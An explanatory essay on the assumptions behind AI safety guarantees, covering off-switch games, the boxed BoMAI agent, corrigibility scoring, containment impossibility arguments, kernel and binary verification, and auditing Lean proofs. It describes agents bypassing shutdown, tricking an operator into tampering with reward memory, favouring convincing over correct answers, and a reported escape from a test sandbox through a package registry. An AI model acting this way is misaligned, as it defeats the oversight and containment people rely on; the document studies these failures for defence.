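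The faulty agent still treats the human's orders as evidence about θ, but its formula values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these games, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. No game yields more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because this agent treats the command only as more evidence about θ.

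Carey then tried several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command. The human orders the safe option and then shuts down any agent that ignores her, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if there is a route to the risky outcome that avoids the point where the command works, the faulty agent takes it.
- They can give the agent a large reward for shutting down. Then agents with the correct formula shut down too, and nobody gets any value from them.
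- They can compensate the agent for shutting down with exactly what it expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the agent a little, and fails if avoiding it earns the agent a little.

Carey concludes that designers should look for guarantees with weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module rather than of an entire set of beliefs and values. People need an off switch mainly when other safeguards have failed, so a theorem that assumes a correct value model does not cover the cases where the switch matters most. Hard-coded shutdown depends on the shutdown module working and on the agent being unable to bypass it. Engineers can verify the module like other software, but showing that the agent cannot bypass it is as difficult as establishing effect exclusivity, which is a similar condition.

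### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to design an agent with no reason to influence the outside world. Their Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises only its reward for the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. Nothing the agent causes outside can therefore change the rewards it is maximising.

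This argument is about the real room, but the agent acts on a world-model that it learns from experience. Two world-models may fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator gives, and in the other, it is the number in the computer's memory. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory before. But an agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later alters the memory.

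Cohen and colleagues' solution is to penalise memory use. If a world-model needs ℓ cells of memory to compute what happens during an episode, its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. This is meant to favour models of the room alone, which should need less memory than models that also include the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, roughly, its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent caused in the same episode. Their theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

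The proof combines three facts:

1. With enough experience, the agent's most probable model predicts accurately.
2. If β is small enough, that model probably uses no more memory than the true environment needs.
3. Every accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that.

So the agent's model must eventually be benign. The first two facts depend on the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and the third is itself an assumption.

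Suppose β is 0.01. If a non-benign model needs three more cells than a benign one, the penalty makes it a million times less probable at the start. If the memory assumption fails and the non-benign model needs no extra cells, the penalty lowers both models' probabilities equally, however small β is.

Without the other assumption, the agent may never find an accurate model, and the best model it finds may not be benign. Cohen and colleagues can make the assumption plausible by including every computable environment among the hypotheses, but then no real computer can run the algorithm, which they describe as "not remotely tractable". A practical version would need far fewer hypotheses, and these would almost certainly not include the true environment, which contains the operator and the world outside.

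| Assumption | Could an engineer test it? |
|---|---|
| The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses | No. Bad predictions would count against it, but good ones cannot establish it |
| Accurate models that are not benign need more memory | Yes, in small experiments |
| No information leaves the room during an episode | Partly, by measuring known channels such as sound and radio |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | Partly, by inspection |

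Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the memory assumption. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, the ones built for larger environments used more memory. This is only a proof of concept, since none of these agents had to choose between a benign and a non-benign model. A more direct test would be to train predictors of different sizes on a toy room where tampering is possible and record how much memory each kind of model needs.

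The room has to be secure as well. If it contained a phone, the agent could persuade the operator to call somebody who could influence the reward before the episode ended, which would make outside influence useful to the agent again. Even if every assumption is true, the theorem does not establish when the benign period begins, and an operator cannot tell from good behaviour so far that it has begun.

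The theorem also covers only the agent's ambition, not the quality of its answers. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. They do not consider this a dangerous failure, because people can correct it by trial and error. That seems too optimistic when the first faulty answer could do serious harm, as a faulty bridge design could.

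### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a system that blocks actions when the risk of harm is too high, even though nobody knows which theory of harm is true. The system considers several theories, each with its own estimate of the risk, and uses the highest estimate. If three theories put the risk of an action at 1%, 3% and 8%, and one of them is true, the real risk is at most 8%. The paper also proves relations between the probability of the true theory and those of its rivals, and derives its bounds on harm from them.

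Like BoMAI's theorem, this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If some fourth theory is true, the real risk might be 90%. Adding more pessimistic theories makes this less likely, but it also makes the system block more harmless actions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a similar approach to an AI that only answers questions. People define which events count as harmful. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by α or more, compared with giving no answer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) This limits how much an answer can increase the risk, but not how high the risk can be. With α = 0.5, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, which could raise a risk of 1% to about 1.6%, or a risk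 of 50% to about 62%. The guardrail also depends on honest and reasonably accurate predictions of harm, and the paper recommends a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In the off-switch game, the agent defers only because it expects the human's decision to be useful. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. (A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown.) The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

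1. Deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: 0 if the off switch stays as it was, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: 0 if it preserves future options, and as low as −1 otherwise.
5. The task: between −B and B.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, are in decreasing order and must satisfy three inequalities. The first, α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, ensures that the agent loses more by bypassing the human than it could gain in truthfulness, impact and task performance together. Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth, leave the switch working and avoid irreversible effects.

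For example, the weights could be 200, 150, 110, 100 and 1, with B = 20, which covers the values of +10 and −20 used earlier. An agent that bypasses the human loses 400 points for deference. It could gain at most 220 points for truthfulness, 100 for impact and 40 for the task, or 360 in total, so it waits. It waits even if the human is wrong half the time, whereas the agent in the off-switch game would act.

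The limit B is essential, because if the agent could gain 500 points on the task by overriding a veto, that would outweigh the 400 it lost. Engineers can enforce this assumption by capping the task score.

The assumption about human judgement is still needed to conclude that the agent benefits people. With an overseer who errs at rate e, the result is still worth 8 − 12e, which is negative when e is above 2/3. People would then be better off without the agent, even though it is perfectly corrigible. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. To guarantee that the agent does no harm on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions: the overseer always presses the switch when, on the information she has, going ahead is worse than stopping, and shutting down is not harmful on average. An overseer who vetoes everything satisfies the first assumption, so the guarantee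 is compatible with an agent that achieves nothing.

In practice the agent would have to learn its scores from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure is then at most C(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, ε₂ is the largest error in its total score over all possible histories, and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 0.14 (if the smallest impact penalty is 0.5). Even with perfect planning, guaranteeing a failure probability below 1% requires the largest error to stay under about 0.02 points, although deference alone can change the total score by 400 points. A sign error like Carey's in the deference score would produce an error of 400, which puts the bound far above 1, so it would no longer limit the probability of failure.

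An engineer can measure the average error on test cases but not the largest error over every possible history. Nayebi's theorem for agents that act over many steps uses mean squared error, which is easier to estimate. But an estimate is reliable only for situations like those in the test data, and Nayebi names data coverage and generalisation as the main remaining difficulty.

### The argument that containment is impossible

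Impossibility theorems have assumptions too. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, based theirs on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always decide correctly whether a given program will harm people.
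2. For any program T and input I, write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the world. So the new program does harm exactly if T stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

To get from this to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues need two more premises. The first is that a superintelligence can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. The second, which is part of their definition of containment, is that a container must block the AI when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

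A container that refuses whatever it cannot decide can still prevent the harm, although it does not fit this definition. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes this precise. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs that a gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P. No such set exists if O includes every safe program, but finding one can be easy if O is smaller. One gatekeeper of this kind already in use is the checker for eBPF programs (small extensions to an operating-system kernel), which admits only programs that it can prove safe.

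Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A gatekeeper that is allowed to refuse can limit its errors to refusing things that are harmless.

A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program also fails to certify some safe ones. For any such gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The gatekeeper never issues that certificate, so the search never ends and the program does nothing forbidden.

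Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and error-free methods settled the safety of 98.2%. Very simple rules do worse as systems grow. A rule that admits only systems with no forbidden action accepted 71.9% of safe systems with three states, but 47.3% of those with five. These systems are tiny, so the figures show little about how much a gatekeeper would have to refuse from a real agent.

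In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk question the premise about arbitrary programs. They argue that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible one. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem, they note, even though no general procedure exists for proving or refuting mathematical statements. They add that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes building AIs from operations with proven properties and requiring the AIs to halt.

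Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They think restricted programs could not handle the hardest problems people want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. Today's coding agents also fall outside the restriction that CSER suggests, because they routinely run programs they have just written. But a container can restrict the agent's effects without restricting its computations, as the spending gate does.

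The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so someone could in principle check them all, but Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a real machine has far too many. Even if the checker only has to predict a program's first T steps, in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle considers a program that asks the checker for a verdict on itself and then does the opposite. A checker that is always right about the first T steps must spend roughly T steps on this program.

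A sandbox doesn't require predicting what the AI will do, but Kang and Kim note that it depends on effect exclusivity instead. Their example is the escape of OpenAI's agents from an isolated test environment in July 2026, a failure in which the undecidability of harm played no role. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry (a service that supplies software components), the one part with limited internet access.

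## Choosing which assumptions to prove and which to state

An auditor who has listed a proof's assumptions has to decide whether to prove each one or just state it. Proving an assumption usually takes much more work than stating it, and some are impossible to prove. Where a proof is possible, it normally depends on new assumptions about something else.

### What stating an assumption gains

Stating an assumption keeps a theorem general. Suppose the developers of the spending gate prove that the source code never lets the counter exceed 100, and state the assumption that the compiler translates the code correctly. Their theorem applies to every correct compiler and every type of processor. If they prove the same fact about one compiled file instead, they no longer have to trust a compiler, but the theorem covers only that file, and they have to redo the proof each time they recompile the gate.

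The same trade-off exists whenever developers prove an assumption instead of stating it. If they prove assumption A from other statements, B1 to Bk, the guarantee now depends on the Bs. The Bs together imply A, but A may be true when one of the Bs is false, so the new guarantee covers no more situations than the old one, and often fewer. In return, the developers get better evidence, provided the Bs are easier to check than A. For example, it is much easier to check that a processor adds two numbers as its manual describes than to check that a compiler with millions of lines of code makes no mistakes.

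Stating an assumption also lets people divide the work. The 2009 proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel assumed that the compiler was correct, and a later project removed that assumption without redoing the original proof. But somebody has to check a stated assumption everywhere the system runs, so an operator with gates in 50 offices has to check the clock in all 50.

Some assumptions can't be proved, including the assumption that the specification expresses what people want. No one can prove today what a bank will charge next year, either. And a proof about one layer of a computer needs premises about the layer beneath it, so any proof about the lowest layer in the model depends on something unproved.

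### Two arguments about the limits of proof

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not accounted for. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the error, because the specification also left out the moon.

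Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers cannot write a program for the world in all its detail. They pick out certain objects and properties, and this selection is their model.
2. They write both the program and the specification in the terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree, which is a relation between two descriptions.
4. The running program acts on the world itself, including everything the model left out.

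A proof of this kind therefore cannot establish that the model fits the world. Smith added that nobody had a general theory of how models relate to the world, and he thought "relative consistency" was a better term than "correctness" for what such proofs show.

The main reply is that all applied mathematics has this limit. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise (1989), treats verification as an ordinary case of applied mathematics, in which people prove things about a model and judge separately how well the model fits. This seems right, but it is more reassuring for bridges than for AI agents, because engineers have compared their models of steel beams with real beams for well over a century, while most models of what an agent can do to its surroundings are new.

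James Fetzer (1988) made a related argument about the computer itself in *Program Verification*. One can prove with certainty what a program does on an abstract machine, because the machine is defined by its rules. Whether a physical machine follows those rules has to be checked by observation, so one can prove only that the program will have a certain effect if the machine follows them.

Fetzer's paper caused an angry dispute, in which verification researchers replied that they had never claimed anything more. They also argued that, for most programs, a software bug is much more likely to cause a failure than a broken processor, so a proof that leaves only the processor to trust removes most of the risk. That argument is weaker if an attacker can make the hardware misbehave, as row-hammer attacks do. Smith and Fetzer showed that a proof about a real system will always rest on some unproved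 assumption, but engineers still have to decide how far down in the system to put it.

### seL4: from source code to binary

The original seL4 proof showed that the kernel's C code implements its specification. It assumed that the compiler, gcc, would turn this code into machine code with the same behaviour. This assumption could be false if gcc has a bug or handles an obscure rule of C differently from the proof.

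Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed this assumption without verifying gcc. They checked what it had produced. For each function in the kernel, their tools:

1. translated the machine code into logic, using a formal description of the ARM processor's instructions;
2. put this translation and the C function into a common form;
3. asked automatic solvers to look for any case in which the two behave differently.

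If no such case exists for any function, then everything the original proof established about the C code is also true of the binary, the file of machine code that the processor runs. The method worked for every function in the original proof at a moderate gcc optimisation setting, and for most of them at a higher one. An auditor now has to trust the description of ARM, the translation tools and the solvers instead of the compiler.

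The seL4 developers still list these assumptions:

- The small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct. It mostly handles entering and leaving the kernel.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, restricted or trustworthy.
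- The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it.
- For the proof about secrecy only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this to be false of timing channels, so the proof does not cover them.

### xv6: down to the processor model

A recent proof about another kernel removes several assumptions of this kind. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor standard. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the kernel file and the initial disk image, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the linker or the other build tools. If a compiler bug put a fault into those bytes, the proof would fail.

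The model includes eight processor cores running at once, address translation, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power cuts at any moment. The proof therefore covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the management of the address cache, which the seL4 developers have to assume are correct. On top of the kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove facts about what a user sees. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

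The theorem implies that any unverified program run inside a sandbox cannot modify files, except those already open when it started. The program can write anything to the console until the next restart, but the kernel stays intact. As with PocketFlow, this guarantee needs no assumption about how the program behaves. But the proof does not show that one process cannot leak data to another, so Lampson's confinement problem remains unsolved on this kernel. seL4 offers more here because it has a proof about information flow.

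The assumptions now concern the machine:

- Each core behaves as the official RISC-V model describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in that model during their work, so this assumption had been false in at least one detail.
- Memory accesses take effect in a fairly strict order. The RISC-V standard allows chips to reorder writes more freely, and a chip that does so falls outside the theorem.
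- The disk writes each sector completely or not at all.
- The other devices behave like the models that the researchers wrote for them.
- At every start, memory contains the bytes of the kernel file. Whatever loads them has to work.

Earlier proofs also depended on most of these assumptions. A proof about C code fails in practice too if memory behaves strangely, but that problem is hidden inside a broad assumption that the compiler and machine together do what C requires. Extending the proof down a layer splits that assumption into narrower ones that people can test separately. It also gives the auditor more items to check, including some that only a hardware engineer could judge.

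The theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require it to output anything, so it would also hold for a model in which the kernel never started. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled out this vacuous case by running xv6 in an emulator and typing the command.

### Anthropic and Theorem: proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied machine-code proofs to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

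The starting point was fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can cover only the inputs it tries. Claude restated each test as a claim about all inputs below a certain size and then proved the claim, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proof. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes, the results cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries. They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, under these conditions:

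- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program has a single thread, so it does only one thing at a time.
- The program is one self-contained RISC-V file that loads no other libraries when it runs.
- Linux behaves as the model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

The third condition matters most for users. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people also link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the verified files use a simpler one called musl. Someone who runs the x86 version is therefore running a different file. The RISC-V proof still gives them good evidence about the source code, but they have to trust the compiler again, because a bug in it could affect one version and not the other. Removing the compiler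 from the trusted base helps only people who run the exact file in the theorem.

Leip describes an attempt to prove things about x86 files that use glibc, which requires even more specific assumptions. One reason is that glibc contains several versions of common functions and chooses among them according to the processor. A proof about the running program has to follow whichever version glibc chooses, so the theorem assumes one particular processor, the one in the developers' test machine. On that processor, glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The theorem also assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, that nothing outside interferes with the process, and that nobody has changed glibc's optional settings. It still holds if the program crashes during start-up,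 before its main function begins.

A proof may also cover only part of the software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference library at machine-code level, for the ARM processors found in most phones. But according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the binary they verified was a harness, a program built around the library for one-to-one sessions and messages, and it does not include the whole library. Applying the proof to a messaging app that calls the library differently requires assuming that the difference does not affect those properties.

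All these proofs concern ordinary software. They are relevant to AI agents because a containment layer is ordinary software too. The same methods could remove Python or a compiler from that layer's trusted base, but not the people, banks and websites an agent deals with.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* goes much further, proposing to use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to prove facts about an AI system's effects on the world. Whether this is realistic depends on how accurate the world model can be, because the proofs assume that it is correct.

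Andrew Dickson objects that nobody has produced such a proof for a physically deployed system. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

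Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are even harder to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, one would need detailed data about the body's initial state.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. It can give limits for a quantity instead of an exact value, for example that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the limits include whatever really happens, a proof that covers everything within them also covers the real system. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

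A car's braking distance illustrates both the reply and its drawback. Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed v that brakes at rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres. On a wet road it might manage only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres. A model with one exact figure for braking will often be wrong. A model with only a lower limit of 4 m/s² is true on both roads, and a car that keeps a 50-metre gap is safe on both. To cover ice, the limit might have to fall to 1 m/s², and the gap would grow to 200 metres. The model would then be true in more conditions, but a car that keeps that gap is hardly usable in traffic.

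The disagreement is largely about whether there are limits wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. Such limits exist for braking because engineers understand friction. Nobody knows how to state them for the effect of a conversation on a person's beliefs, so Dickson's objection seems strong there. Some proposals avoid the problem by choosing a narrower property. For example, guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a fixed list requires a way to compare sequences but no model of the human body. The guarantee then depends on whether the list is complete.

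Ammann adds two further defences. A monitor can compare the world with the model and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ. The proof can also cover a short period instead of the indefinite future, since predicting a power grid for two minutes is easier than predicting it for a year. In one such design, an advanced AI controls the system only while a proof shows that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. But the backup has to work, and it cannot undo some harms, such as the release of private data.

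Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build world models, though any particular model may still be false. Dickson is right that no proof guarantees a physical outcome unconditionally, as Fetzer had argued, but conditional proofs about physical systems can still be useful. Engineers already rely on them in railways and aviation, where the equipment is limited and well understood.

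The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use world models and proofs to check what another AI may do. Its intended applications were in engineered settings such as energy networks. These settings are more promising places to start than human psychology because their operators already have models of the equipment and years of measurements to test those models against.

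### Four questions to ask about each assumption

An assumption may be provable if it concerns a fixed artefact, such as a source file, a binary or a written policy. For assumptions about a bank, a user or next year's network traffic, the options are to state the assumption and test it, or to redesign the system so that it no longer depends on it.

**Can the assumption change?** A proof about a binary doesn't cover the next release, so developers need to be able to rerun it for each build. If an assumption can change while the system is running, a proof made beforehand is not enough, and the operator also needs a monitor or a design that prevents the change.

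Developers should first try to prove the assumptions that an attacker or the agent itself could make false. These are the most serious because an intelligent adversary looks for exactly the cases that tests missed. Other assumptions fail because an operator makes a mistake, or by chance, as when a memory chip wears out. Tests can show roughly how often chance failures happen.

**How much work would a proof take, and what would it assume?** AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. The original seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, while the xv6 project took Kaashoek and Zeldovich 102 days, including building their framework. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof of compiler correctness that took about 96 hours with an AI agent, compared with several months for a similar proof by hand.

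The effort a proof takes still varies with the property and the code. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 180 for each machine instruction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the library proofs have about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 each. The library proofs establish less, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time.

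People also have to read whatever the checker cannot judge. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Nobody needs to read the proof, but reading the other 26,000 lines carefully once, at 100 lines an hour, would take more than six working weeks. If proving an assumption would replace it with several that are no easier to check, it is probably better to state the original.

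Applied to the spending gate, the questions give different answers for different assumptions:

| Assumption | Fixed artefact? | When can it change? | Who could make it false? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate finishes one request before starting the next | Yes | At each release | The agent, by sending two requests together | Prove it, and rerun the proof at each release |
| No amount is negative | Yes | At each release | The agent | Make the gate reject negative amounts, and prove that it does |
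| There is only one counter | No | Whenever someone adds a copy | The operator | Redesign around one shared ledger |
| The clock is right | No | At any time | The operator, an attacker or a faulty time service | Refuse a second reset for the same date, then state and monitor the rest |
| The bank charges what the gate approved | No | At any time | The bank | State it, put it in the contract and check the statements |
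| Every payment passes through the gate | Partly | With any new tool, password or software flaw | The agent or the operator | Split it into parts |

The last row, effect exclusivity, gets a mixed answer because it combines several claims. The developers should prove that the gate's code never reveals the bank password to the agent, since that claim concerns a small fixed program. Another claim, that nobody gives the agent a company card, depends on people, so the developers can only state it and have someone check.

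A third part is that the agent cannot break out through the operating system. This concerns a fixed artefact, and the xv6 proof shows that such results are possible. But Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, several thousand times as many as xv6. Any one machine uses only a fraction of them, but that is still far more than anyone has verified in this way. For now, a developer who needs Linux has to state this part as an assumption and limit what the agent can reach. A developer who can run the gate and the agent on a small verified kernel could replace most of the assumption with a proof, but would then have to check that the hardware matches the kernel's model.

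## Checking the proof for axioms, gaps and contradictions

Developers give the auditor proof files and a claim about them, such as "the gate is formally verified", but the files may establish less than the claim suggests. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is useful evidence, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and according to the post nobody has yet run these tests on them systematically.

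An audit of proof files takes five steps:

1. Rebuild everything from source, using recorded versions of the proof checker, its libraries and the software that the proof is about.
2. List every axiom and every unfinished step.
3. List the hypotheses of each main theorem.
4. Find a concrete case in which all those hypotheses are true at once.
5. Compare the theorems with the public claim, item by item.

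The checker's version matters because a new release can change the result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small self-audit of 26 Lean files behind statements on one website. Six kernels (the core programs that check each step of a proof) accepted all 26. But under the newest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on an axiom missing from the site's published lists. The extra axiom was standard and harmless. The last step of the audit found that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

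### What the listing commands show

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through earlier results. Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three standard axioms (propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice), and any other entry needs an explanation. An unfinished step, marked by "sorry" in place of a proof, appears in the list as sorryAx. The command also lists the extra axiom in Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

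Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. In Dafny, `dafny audit` scans a whole program instead of tracing one theorem. It reports statements the author told Dafny to assume, lemmas without proofs, and claims about external code that Dafny cannot check.

None of these commands is designed to list a theorem's ordinary hypotheses. Suppose a developer of the spending gate wants to assume that no payment request is negative. If the developer writes this as a hypothesis, the theorem reads "if every request in this run is at least 0, the counter never exceeds 100". That theorem is true, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. The developer could instead add the axiom "every integer is at least 0", which the command would list. This axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic, because −50 is an integer, so any theorem that depends on it is worthless.

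An auditor can see a theorem's hypotheses with Lean's `#check` command, which prints the full statement, including any conditions Lean has added from elsewhere in the file. The auditor then has to look up the definitions, since one short name may stand for several conditions.

Published AI-written proofs often have clean axiom lists. *ProofGate*, an automatic audit tool, examined 635 proofs from two AI provers and found no unfinished steps and no extra axioms, apart from some that express trust in the compiler. A clean list is necessary but reveals little about what a theorem means. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number. The axiom list exposes two of these six, and rechecking the compiled file exposes another.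 The remaining three redefine the symbols, so they pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, and only reading the definitions exposes them.

### Testing whether the hypotheses conflict

An auditor can use the checker to try to prove a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If the attempt succeeds, the theorem is vacuous, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, because a contradiction may just be hard to find.

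A concrete example is better evidence. For the spending gate, if a counter at $60 and a single request for $30 satisfy every hypothesis, the hypotheses cannot contradict each other. Somebody should be able to calculate or run the example, because if the axioms themselves were contradictory, the checker would also accept a false claim that an example exists.

One example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that the theorem is not completely vacuous, but the hypotheses may still exclude cases that matter. The auditor also has to check which legitimate inputs each hypothesis excludes.

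### The audit of SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly. Others can check the certificate instead of rerunning the program. SP1 records each instruction as a row of numbers, which must satisfy a set of equations called constraints. If an incorrect row could satisfy them, someone might be able to get a certificate for a computation that never happened.

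In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1, covering 62 kinds of RISC-V instruction. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an article on the Ethereum Foundation's website, Gunton (2026) compared this announcement with the proof files.

The theorem for the ADD instruction is typical. It has three hypotheses: the row satisfies the constraints, the row is a real instruction, not padding, and its starting values match the state of the machine. The conclusion is that SP1's version of ADD leaves the machine in the same state as the official RISC-V model.

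This property, called soundness, means that SP1 accepts no incorrect steps. The theorems do not cover completeness, which would mean that SP1 can handle every correct step. They also apply to only one row at a time. Combining the rows into a whole run requires further assumptions, such as memory staying consistent between steps, which the announcement did disclose.

The proofs use four axioms of their own:

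- An interface between a simulated machine and its host is off.
- SP1's own memory protection is off.
- Two nearly identical axioms state that a RISC-V check on memory permissions always succeeds.

The axiom about memory protection matters most to an operator, because the theorems do not cover SP1 with the protection on. In that setting, the constraints no longer force SP1 to check each instruction against the loaded program. The two axioms about permissions are more like unfinished proofs. They should be true of SP1, which always runs in the most privileged mode and sets no restrictions. The developers assumed them instead of proving them because the permission check contains a loop that Lean could not evaluate within its limits.

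Gunton also lists every type of hypothesis in the theorems. Many are harmless. Some only select which instruction a theorem is about, and one follows from the others. The memory theorems assume isValidMemConfig, which combines seven conditions on the machine's settings. These conditions match the way SP1 runs, but nobody has derived them from the constraints.

The hypothesis that excluded a real bug was in the theorem for JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to another address. The RISC-V standard requires the machine to add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to 0. SP1 omitted the second step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1001, the correct target is 1000, but SP1 rejects 1001.

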